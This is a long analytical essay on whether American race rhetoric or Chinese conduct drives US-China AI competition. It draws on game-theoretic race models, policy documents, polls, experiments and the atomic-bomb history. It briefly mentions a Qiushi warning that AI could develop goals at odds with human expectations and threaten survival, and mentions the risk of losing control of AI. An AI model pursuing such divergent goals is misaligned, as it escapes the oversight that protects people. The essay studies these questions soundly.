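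Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. For two teams with µ set at 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 0% |
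| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's gains too little from cutting corners on safety to justify the risk. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk, and if its rival is also weak, the winner will be a team that cut corners. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, because the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1.

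Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4 and enmity is 1. The leader's safety level is 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader were more careful, the runner-up could overtake it by dropping all precautions, and would have nothing to lose by doing so. If enmity is 0.5 instead, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, because the runner-up would rather let the leader win than take that risk.

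In the model, teams either know a capability correctly or don't know it at all, but a false belief is easy to add. Suppose the leader is 0.8 ahead but believes it is only 0.2 ahead. At an enmity of 1, it cuts its safety level from 0.8 to 0.2. This raises the risk of disaster from 20 to 80 per cent, even though the leader would have won without the cut. Better information would help this leader, although in the model information makes things worse on average.

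The runner-up's enmity limits how cautious the leader can be. If American talk of dominance makes Chinese developers dread an American victory more, a careful American company has to give up some of its own precautions to stay ahead, even if no American dislikes or misjudges China.

In Armstrong and colleagues' highly simplified model, every team has the same enmity towards every other, but an American company may fear a Chinese victory much more than a domestic competitor's. The leading American companies also compete closely with one another, which would give them a reason to hurry even if nobody mentioned China.

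Some experimental evidence suggests that competitors take more risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Telling a country that it is losing may therefore be more dangerous than telling it that the race is close, though players in an experiment have far less at stake than a real AI laboratory.

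Mistrust could make this worse. A theoretical paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), finds that when companies doubt their rivals' rationality, there may be no stable outcome in which they avoid disaster. In one version of its model, extra risk matters little to companies that already face severe danger, because they have little left to lose. A developer that expects a reckless rival to cause a catastrophe anyway might reason similarly.

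None of this shows what real developers do. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. But Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model suggests that a company can slow down while still wanting China to stay behind.

### Can competition speed up safety work?

In Armstrong's model, precautions can only slow a team down. Roussel and colleagues assume something similar when they call safety "a tax on capability". But research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer and easier to sell, so a company in a hurry has a reason to do it. Fear of a foreign rival also gives companies a reason to protect their models from theft.

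Race talk can even support a request for more oversight. In its 2025 submission on Trump's AI Action Plan, Anthropic pointed to China's progress and backed American dominance in AI. It also asked the government to develop "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system" (quoted in Abiri). Competition is less likely to encourage precautions that mainly cause delay, such as holding back a model until outsiders have finished testing it.

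The overlap between safety and capability also makes cooperation harder. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that joint safety research could improve a rival's AI, expose sensitive information or give the rival a chance to do harm. Governments would have these worries even if they stopped talking about a race. Race talk adds the political problem that Xiao described and makes even sharing information sensitive.

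### Contact between the two countries

The Chinese participant in Shanghai who complained about the Action Plan, as Transformer reported, was describing this political problem. Anyone in China who proposed slowing down would have to explain why the country should wait while the Americans tried to dominate it. But Beijing already favoured lighter rules before the Action Plan, having dropped its licensing proposal two years earlier.

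Conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders over his appearance with two Chinese scientists at an event on Capitol Hill in spring 2026, accusing him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. The event went ahead, and soon afterwards the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, led by Bessent. The attacks didn't stop the administration from considering talks, but they may have had more effect on less prominent researchers, who can avoid such attention by declining an invitation.

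Both governments have also restricted travel. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets or be detained. Since 2020 the United States has barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. Concerns about espionage and military technology could explain both policies without any race narrative.

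Official cooperation continued despite the race talk, although it produced little. In November 2023, a year after the first broad chip controls, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. The signatories recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they needed to work together to address it. According to Abiri, the declaration's only binding commitment was to meet again.

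Abiri blames great-power rivalry for such weak agreements. But the G7's Hiroshima Process, which he also mentions, relies on voluntary reports too. The G7 is a group of wealthy democracies that doesn't include China, so having a rival in the negotiations can't be the only reason governments avoid firm commitments.

In its 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed obligations, OpenAI argued for leaving the matter to the federal government. As part of that case, it listed the Bletchley Declaration, which imposed almost no obligations, among the Biden administration's efforts on AI safety.

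American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. They issued no joint statement. The main achievement was that the officials had discussed the dangers directly. Six months later, their presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

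Neither government has been willing to accept binding limits on its most advanced AI. Washington has argued that authoritarian competitors would ignore a global pause, while Beijing has opposed any framework that might contain China's progress. Softer language might make it easier for them to meet, but it wouldn't give either a way to check that the other was keeping an agreement.

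## Is China's behaviour, not American rhetoric, driving the competition?

Many supporters of a tough American policy think softer language would change little, because they don't believe language started the competition. Some say that great powers compete over powerful technology whatever their leaders say. Others point to China's aims, especially its claim to Taiwan, or to Chinese AI programmes that began before American calls for a sprint to superintelligence. They also warn that underestimating a rival can be as dangerous as provoking one. These arguments are stronger evidence that the two countries would be rivals anyway than that China is racing to superintelligence.

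### The structural argument

The broadest version comes from John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago. He is a structural realist, who thinks great powers compete because of how the international system is built, not because of their leaders or ideologies. Liu, Zhao and Yang (2024) asked him whether AI could change that in *John Mearsheimer says he hopes future China-US ties could prove him wrong*, an interview for the Global Times. He said it couldn't, because there would still be no higher authority to rescue a state in trouble, and powerful states would still sometimes have bad intentions. He expects AI to affect how states compete, as nuclear weapons did, but not whether they do.

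Mearsheimer starts, like Herz and Jervis, from the lack of a common authority over states, but he draws a harsher conclusion. In his view, a state can never be sure of its rivals' intentions, so it is safest when it is the most powerful state in its region and no rival dominates another region. A state that only wants security then has much the same reason to compete as one that wants to expand.

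His theory can also explain the race talk. He dates the end of American dominance to about 2017, when he thinks China became a great power, and he says relations became much more hostile after that. American fears of losing an AI race date largely from the same year. If China's growing power caused both the fear and the competition, American officials could stop talking about a race without slowing the competition.

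Mearsheimer doesn't blame China, though. He told his interviewers that the Chinese were not "the bad guys", and that China was right to turn its wealth into military strength. His account doesn't support Americans who say that China's conduct is the problem, because it implies that a well-behaved China would have provoked much the same response.

The theory explains rivalry better than it explains particular policies. The lack of a world government can't alone explain why the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022 but Trump agreed to sell it the H200 in 2025, because that condition was the same in both years. Mearsheimer could answer that governments sometimes ignore the pressures on them, as he thinks the Americans did when they pursued engagement with China after the Cold War. But if domestic politics can override those pressures for years, lobbying and race talk could matter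 too. *Addressing the China Challenge*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, defends realism in general but complains that the structural version "swallowed realism whole".

Mearsheimer himself accepts that words can make a dangerous situation worse. He criticised Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, for provocative remarks on a visit to Taiwan, and said it was in America's interest "to not speak loudly" about the island.

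### China's military aims

Taiwan is the best example for people who think China's aims drive the competition. China claims the island, has never ruled out taking it by force, and held large live-fire exercises around it after Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022. The claim is decades older than modern AI, so American talk of an AI race didn't create it, and toning down that talk wouldn't make China give it up. If the United States held back on military AI, China might use the resulting advantage against Taiwan, as an expansionist state would.

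China's armed forces have their own reasons to want AI. The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". China's policy of military-civil fusion also aims to share technology and expertise between companies, universities and the armed forces. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, Johnson (2025) expects the Communist Party to shape advanced AI around "internal security and political-military integration". Military-civil fusion makes China's intentions harder to judge, because a data centre built for online shopping could later serve the army. An American official could worry about that without believing that the two countries are in a race.

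Beijing could say something similar about the United States. The Pentagon had made AI central to its plans before China published its 2017 strategy, and now has agreements with Scale AI and Anthropic. It is also debatable whether China's aims in Taiwan are expansionist, since its leaders regard the island as their own territory, though the threat to people in Taiwan is the same either way.

China's aims are therefore strong evidence of a rivalry over Taiwan but weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence. An army can improve its drones, target recognition and cyber operations with AI far short of superintelligence. Serious military rivals can also reach agreements. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) describes the rivalry and the rapid development of AI as "on a collision course", but it is about how Washington can manage the risk of war.

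### The extraction accusations

In 2026 American AI companies accused Chinese companies of copying their models through distillation, which means training a model to imitate a more advanced one using that model's answers. According to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in February. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

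On 23 April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind. A day earlier a House committee had advanced a bill to list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

China's embassy in Washington called the claim "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*) and objected to "the unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, 2026). A commentary from a centre at Fudan University described the memo as a sign of "deeper U.S. unease over China's AI advances", especially in open-source models.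 The two governments had a similar exchange in September.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused. The passages of the memo that reporters quoted attribute the activity to entities based in China, not to the Chinese government. But if the accusations are true, Chinese behaviour was enough to change American policy. Anthropic would probably have complained about 24,000 fake accounts even if they had belonged to an American competitor.

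Distillation lets a developer catch up using less compute, but it is a poor way to reach superintelligence first, because a model trained to imitate another tends to acquire abilities the other already has. American export controls probably made distillation more tempting, since a developer short of chips has more to gain from copying.

### Which programmes came first?

Johnson makes the most detailed argument from timing. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was "a key strategic lever" in global technological competition. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In May 2023 the city announced measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI". Aschenbrenner's essay and the U.S.-China Commission's call for a new Manhattan Project both came out in 2024, so neither can explain why Chinese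 officials first took an interest in AGI.

The order is less clear alongside earlier American steps:

| Year | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | | Obama administration publishes three reports on AI |
| 2017 | State Council publishes its AI plan | Altman reportedly tells officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" |
| 2018 | Xi calls AI a "key strategic lever" | |
| 2020 | Beijing's institute for general AI opens | |
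| 2021 | | National Security Commission on AI asks for tighter export controls |
| 2022 | | Chip export controls begin; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | City of Beijing announces measures on AGI | |
| 2024 | | Aschenbrenner and the U.S.-China Commission call for a sprint to AGI |
| 2025 | State Council publishes the AI+ Initiative | Trump publishes his AI Action Plan |
| 2026 | Five-Year Plan mentions AGI | |

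A Chinese official could use the same dates to argue that the Americans started the competition. Beijing's 2023 measures, for example, came after both ChatGPT and the first chip export controls, and either could have prompted them.

Johnson's earliest evidence also depends on how one translates a Chinese phrase in the 2017 plan, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Johnson takes it to mean AGI, but Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks general-purpose AI was a safe reading at the time. Johnson acknowledges that the term doesn't appear in Xi's 2018 speech, though he thinks the speech presupposed the ambition to build AGI.

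Even a clear chronology wouldn't refute the claim about race talk, because a government can start a modest programme for its own reasons and then expand it in response to what a rival says.

### Does Beijing want general intelligence?

The State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is a plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumption and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. Transformer points out that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and compares it to Internet+, a 2015 initiative to spread the internet in the same way.

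Johnson reads the same document very differently. Because it promotes AI agents and foundation models, the large systems on which developers build other products, he concludes that it "effectively" made applied AGI a national benchmark. That inference is weak, because a government can want every factory to use AI agents without trying to build AGI.

Under the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, officials are to "explore pathways toward the development of" AGI, in Qian's translation. The wording is cautious, and Qian notes that AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary. But the plan treats AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so Qian doubts that the old, harmless translation of the term is still accurate. The distinction supports Johnson's conclusion but weakens some of his evidence, because he had treated a 2025 ministry meeting about "general large models" as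 a sign that AGI had entered industrial policy.

The Five-Year Plan certainly reflects concern about competition. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan, and quotes its reference to "fierce international competition". He finds the approach strikingly similar to Trump's Action Plan. Some of the increase must reflect advances in the technology, since ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021. Paul Triolo, another contributor, notes that the earlier plan also predated the broad American chip controls, and that the new one is more concerned with security and bottlenecks.

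Transformer argues that a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require the government to centralise computing power, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. The Five-Year Plan makes this less certain. It calls for more work on a national computing network, which Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes as a way to pool resources and send work to underused data centres. That would help many companies run AI on scarce chips, which is different from assembling the chips to train one enormous model. Triolo adds that the plan explores "ultra-large intelligent computing clusters", which would suit an AGI programme better.

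Chinese companies also invest much less. Zhipu AI, whose leaders say they are pursuing AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This gap is weak evidence of what the Chinese companies want, because a company that was eager to race but couldn't get enough chips would also spend less. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer chips and less capital, it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power. They might choose differently if the shortage ended. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy Nvidia's chips is better evidence that the government isn't sprinting.

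### Growing Chinese interest in superintelligence

In September 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and they saw no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

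The evidence has become more mixed since then. In the same month, Alibaba's chief executive called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai claimed its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026, the company MiniMax said AI was generating 80 per cent of its new code. Qian thinks the laboratory and MiniMax are both attempting something close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, although neither uses the term. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

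Qian nevertheless calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are interested in AGI but not convinced it will change everything. Much of the pressure to pursue AGI comes from scientists, who present their research as a contribution to the AI+ Initiative. One of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. Many of these scientists expect AGI to require robots that learn from the physical world, which would take far longer than the software breakthrough American companies predict. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

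Qian attributes this interest to researchers' beliefs, competition between companies and the shortage of chips. This explanation doesn't include American speeches, but it does involve American policy, because the export controls helped create the shortage.

It is also possible to take superintelligence seriously without wanting to race for it. On 16 November 2026 the Party journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, though jacquesthibs notes that the article doesn't call for a slowdown. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that fears about AI should not hold back its development, according to SIA's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their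 own goals.

Qian warns against judging China's determination by how often its officials or executives mention AGI. A company may automate AI research to save money, whatever its government has written. If so, critics of the race narrative shouldn't rely much on the wording of the AI+ Initiative, nor hawks on one phrase in the Five-Year Plan.

### The cost of underestimating a rival

In September 2026 David Sacks argued that because the United States couldn't verify a Chinese promise to slow down, it would be foolish to "just hand the whole ball game to China", the Associated Press reported. Dario Amodei, who wants to slow down, accepts part of this. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his warning that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, was relieved in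 December 2025 that China didn't seem convinced about AGI, but he worried about what it might do if it became convinced late and had to catch up.

The original table for the assurance game leaves out the danger of AI itself. In that table, a country loses 2 points by wrongly trusting a rival and 1 by wrongly racing against it, which makes this argument look attractive. Suppose that if either country races, the risk of an accident takes 2 points from each. A country that races against a restrained rival now loses 3 points instead of 1, because it creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. A country that trusts a racer still loses only 2 by doing so, because the danger is there whatever it does. A government then needs to be only two-fifths confident that its rival will hold back, rather than two-thirds, before it holds back too. These numbers are invented, but people who worry only about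 neglecting the Chinese threat leave out the harm of racing when China would have held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible, and add that a country can influence its rival's choice.

Rivals are also easy to overestimate. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution cited a Stanford report that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Qian disagrees, citing an index from the research group Epoch AI that shows Chinese models still months behind. A Lowy Institute commentary describes China as behind, "but not by years", and expresses doubt that AI would give either country a decisive strategic advantage.

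Qian thinks Americans often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it doesn't have enough advanced chips to turn that power into a lead in AI. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and none had a clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, fear of neglecting the threat will always be a reason to go faster.

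### Rivalry without a race to superintelligence

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a defined goal, and that there is no such thing as a "GDP race". Two countries can compete over economic growth for decades without either winning for good. Much of China's AI effort looks like that kind of competition. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials who want AI throughout the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds Chinese developers competing along "other axes of progress", which Transformer lists as efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, argues that the idea of a single race oversimplifies both countries' goals.

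This kind of competition can still seriously harm the United States. Cheap Chinese models can take customers from American companies, and better robots and drones could help China in a war over Taiwan. So Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke can deny that China is racing to AGI and still call rivalry inevitable for now.

Even if the rivalry is real, race talk may still contribute to the competition. Merton's bank was sound until the rumour spread, but a bank with some bad loans would be a closer comparison. Its depositors have a real reason to worry, yet the bank might survive if they stayed calm. If it fails, the loans and the rumour both contributed.

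Behaviour and rhetoric can also cause each other. China's 2017 plan alarmed Americans, and their alarm probably made it easier to win support for the export controls. The controls then strengthened China's drive for self-reliance.

The same can happen in Beijing. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who runs China's Ministry of State Security, singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in an article about the threats that AI poses to China. According to the Associated Press, the article warned that people could use the models to "weaponize" weaknesses in the country's computer systems. Chen would have had reason to worry about this even if no American had ever talked about winning. But Chinese officials who have heard for years that the United States intends to dominate AI are more likely to assume that it would use the models to attack those systems.

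## What evidence could separate the effect of words from the effect of deeds?

Talk of an AI race, American restrictions and Chinese spending on AI all grew over the same decade, so the timing alone doesn't show which caused the others. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes how race talk went from "a sporadic talking point" to an established position in Washington while policy moved rapidly towards more state support for AI. The talk may have led to the support, but officials who had already decided to spend more would also have had a reason to talk about a race, and a breakthrough such as ChatGPT could have produced both.

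The order of events alone may not show whether a speech led to a policy. A speech can come first because it persuaded people, or because officials had already chosen the policy and were preparing the public for it.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations do predict different things in some situations:

| | Words drive the competition | The rival's deeds drive it | Power or technology drives both |
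| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Timing** | Programmes grow after hostile speeches, even without new policies | Programmes grow after new restrictions or military purchases | Talk and programmes both grow after a breakthrough, in either order |
| **What officials say in private** | They cite the other side's speeches | They cite its chips, budgets and weapons | They would want the technology even without a rival |
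| **Talk and policy diverge** | The rival responds to the talk | The rival responds to the policy | The rival carries on much as before |
| **Talk softens but policy doesn't** | The rival relaxes | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

Talk and policy diverged after July 2025, when the Trump administration promised dominance in AI but loosened its limits on chip sales. Beijing then pressed Chinese companies not to buy the chips. This looks like a response to the talk, perhaps to Howard Lutnick's remarks about getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology, but a government protecting its own chipmakers would have done the same.

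In April 2023, Washington came closest to softening its words without changing its actions. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States wanted "de-risking" rather than "decoupling" from China. The chip controls stayed in place, and China restricted exports of gallium and germanium that summer. This is slight evidence that deeds matter more than words. It is only slight because Sullivan defended the controls in the same speech.

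There is very little evidence about what officials say in private. Private statements also need careful reading, because people promote their own interests in closed meetings too. For example, Sam Altman reportedly made his claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" privately, to intelligence officials.

### What the texts can show

He and Heeks searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for the phrase "AI cold war" and reviewed 62 publications published by 2024. They added policy documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks, chosen for their importance because there were too many to sample systematically. They trace the phrase to a *Wired* article of October 2018. The US National Security Strategy had already named China a "strategic competitor" in 2017, so this particular label came after the change in policy and can't have caused it.

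Their review also complicates the idea that Chinese officials are simply reacting to Americans. They cite Zeng, who argues that Beijing presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the Chinese public. He and Heeks report that this language draws partly on similar American language, but its domestic purpose would remain if Americans changed their tone. They also cite a survey of Chinese military writing in which most experts expected the United States to keep its lead in military AI. That expectation would give China a reason to hurry whatever Americans said.

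He and Heeks looked only at texts that use the phrase, so their review shows what authors claim and whose interests the claims serve, but not what would have happened without the phrase.

Official documents have a different drawback. Their language changed gradually, so there is no single month after which researchers could look for a jump in Chinese spending. The 2002 National Security Strategy welcomed "a strong, peaceful, and prosperous China". By the early 2020s American officials were describing a contest between democracies and autocracies with technology at its centre, while Chinese officials described technology as part of their country's modernisation and accused Washington of protecting its hegemony. Foreign scholars also often work from texts Beijing publishes in English for readers abroad.

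Brown tested directly for a security dilemma in *An Exploration of the Nascent AI Race Dynamics*, a student journal article based on speeches, policies and think-tank reports. He set four conditions: both states seek security, both build up power because they are uncertain, the balance between attack and defence makes this dangerous, and there is a clear cycle of action and reaction. He concluded that the two countries were not yet in a security dilemma over AI but might enter one. His sources go up to 2019, so he could not consider the chip controls, which provide most of the evidence for a cycle.

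### Experiments on the public

Researchers can get around the problem of correlation by randomly assigning what people hear. But no one seems to have published an experiment in which half the respondents read that AI is a race between the United States and China, the other half read that it isn't, and researchers compare the two groups' support for spending, regulation or cooperation.

The closest evidence is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report on American opinion, based on a survey of 2,000 people. Everyone read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". Some then read one of three versions of a short news article. In the first, a senior National Security Council official said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. In the second, Elon Musk warned that the arms race could lead to a catastrophic war.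 The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

GovAI then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if that worsened the arms race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both. Their answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and many therefore saw no conflict between arming and cooperating.

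The official's call to stay ahead made little difference. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, while Hawking's version had little effect. Both versions warned of war, so the difference between them may be partly due to the messenger or to chance. If the effect of Musk's warning is real, race talk that stresses the danger can make people less willing to race. But because all the participants had already read about an arms race, the experiment can't show what the phrase "arms race" did by itself.

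Other experiments have varied how threatening China looks. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* combines a preregistered survey experiment (the researchers fixed the analysis in advance) with a study of CNN and Fox News transcripts from 2010 to 2020. Both channels increasingly portrayed China as a threat. The transcripts alone can't show whether the journalists were exaggerating, since China was also growing stronger. But in the experiment, reading about a Chinese threat increased support for hawkish foreign policy, even when the threat was to another country. It also increased resentment of Asian Americans, especially among Republicans.

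Some evidence comes from outside the United States. *Public Opinion and National Security*, an Oxford thesis (Singer, 2024), reports that people become more willing to bear economic costs when they face technological competition from an adversary. The abstract of *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (Cheng, 2026) doesn't name the country studied, but its references to a sanctioned hardware company and a celebrated domestic AI system suggest China. In a preregistered experiment, nationalist messages about technological threats made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system. Cheng's analysis of social media also found that stories of victimhood from the sanctions had spread into discussion of that system. In this case, a deed (the sanctions) gave rise to a story, which then affected how people saw the foreign AI system.

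Experiments on autonomous weapons come closer to testing the effect of a rival's deeds. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, a survey of 2,500 Americans, support for lethal AI weapons rose when people learned that rivals were already developing them. Michael Horowitz had described a similar result in a lecture, saying that moral qualms "go away" once people hear that adversaries have the technology (The Colgate Maroon-News, *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*). But support in the survey also rose when the developers were allies, which fear of attack can't explain. Perhaps people dislike being left behind by anyone, or take other countries' decisions as a sign that the weapons are acceptable.

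Even these experiments don't completely separate deeds from words, because the respondents only read that a rival had built something. A false report would presumably have had the same effect, as false reports of a missile gap once did. Much race talk consists of claims about what the other country is doing, so even if deeds matter most, exaggerating them could still do harm.

Laboratory games offer a cleaner test of words, because the experimenter can keep the payoffs fixed. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had students play a prisoner's dilemma, called the "Wall Street Game" for some and the "Community Game" for others. About a third cooperated under the first name and about two-thirds under the second. Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found a similar effect, but it disappeared when the players moved in turn and the second could see what the first had done. The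 name seems to have changed what players expected of each other rather than what they wanted. Race talk would do harm in the same way in the assurance game. The results also suggest that words matter most when a government can't see what its rival is doing, though governments may not behave like students.

### From voters to governments

Race talk that frightens voters doesn't necessarily change policy. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 per cent after respondents considered the threat of China leading the world in AI, but half still preferred limits. The pollsters asked the same people twice and had no comparison group, so some may have changed their answers because they recognised the purpose of the question.

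Other polls also suggest that the argument about China has limited influence on voters. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters in April 2026 chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar preference in a poll for a coalition of creative workers, which has its own reasons to want rules. If race talk has helped keep Congress from passing such rules, it has done so by influencing politicians or giving them a justification, rather than by persuading the public.

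Polls can at least show what people believed before a particular piece of rhetoric appeared. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent rated American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10 for importance, and presents this as a sign that the public largely agrees with Trump's AI Action Plan. The survey took place in March and April 2025, before the plan came out, so the plan's language can't have caused these views, though earlier race talk might have. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about a Chinese lead, so RAND infers that the worry comes from broader views of China.

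The same survey gives little sign that worry about Chinese dominance turns people against cooperation. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked respondents whom they would trust to run very capable AI. Among those who chose a type of institution, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership. People who worried more about Chinese dominance were more likely to choose the US government, but not significantly less likely to choose a multinational partnership.

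Americans had beliefs about which country was ahead in AI before the recent race talk. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), three times as many Americans said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was. In GovAI's earlier survey, 52 per cent rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world, and 46 per cent said the same of the United States.

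Researchers can run experiments on officials too. VoxChina's *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* describes one with 1,249 American officials, think-tank staff and international relations scholars, and another with 7,154 scientists working in the United States. Participants judged a research proposal that was the same except for the foreign partner's country. According to SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, 48 per cent of the scientists supported it unconditionally when the partner was in Germany and 30 per cent when the partner was in China. The gap was wider in the policy group, which could reflect years of hostile language or better knowledge of espionage cases. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these two explanations.

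### The German bomb as a check

The atomic bomb is a useful historical check because American leaders believed they were in a race but did not say so in public. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working towards a bomb. The project that followed was secret, and wartime censorship kept it out of the newspapers. German leaders therefore had no American talk of a race to react to when they decided against a crash programme in June 1942, two months before the US Army formally set up the Manhattan Project.

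In late 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Work at Los Alamos continued, and the first test took place two months after Germany surrendered. By then there were other reasons to go on, including the war with Japan and the money already spent. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the project on grounds of conscience, recalled four decades later that its director, General Leslie Groves, had said at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Private remarks like this are the kind of evidence needed to test the explanations, but this one rests on one man's memory.

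The Soviet Union didn't need American speeches to start an atomic bomb programme either. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the silence meant secret work was under way. Soviet spies found out much more. Stalin approved a small programme during the war and made it an urgent priority after Hiroshima.

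Because of the secrecy, this history offers evidence about the effect of a mistaken belief but very little about the effect of rhetoric. The builders' public silence didn't prevent the later race with the Soviet Union, which suggests that quieter language about AI would achieve little if officials kept believing in a Chinese sprint and acting on that belief. But this history can't show whether loud talk of an atomic race would have made matters worse. It also doesn't show that the race depended on the mistake, since scientists everywhere had known about fission since 1939, and the Soviet Union might eventually have built a bomb without an American one to copy.

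### The studies that would help most

The most informative experiment would vary words and deeds separately. Officials would read an invented intelligence briefing about a rival country. In half the briefings, the rival's leader would vow to win the AI race, and in the other half he would call AI an ordinary economic priority. Half of each set would also mention a huge new computing cluster. The officials would then recommend a budget, say whether they favoured talks, and estimate the chance that the rival would hold back if their own country did. Nobody has measured this last estimate, which is p in the assurance game.

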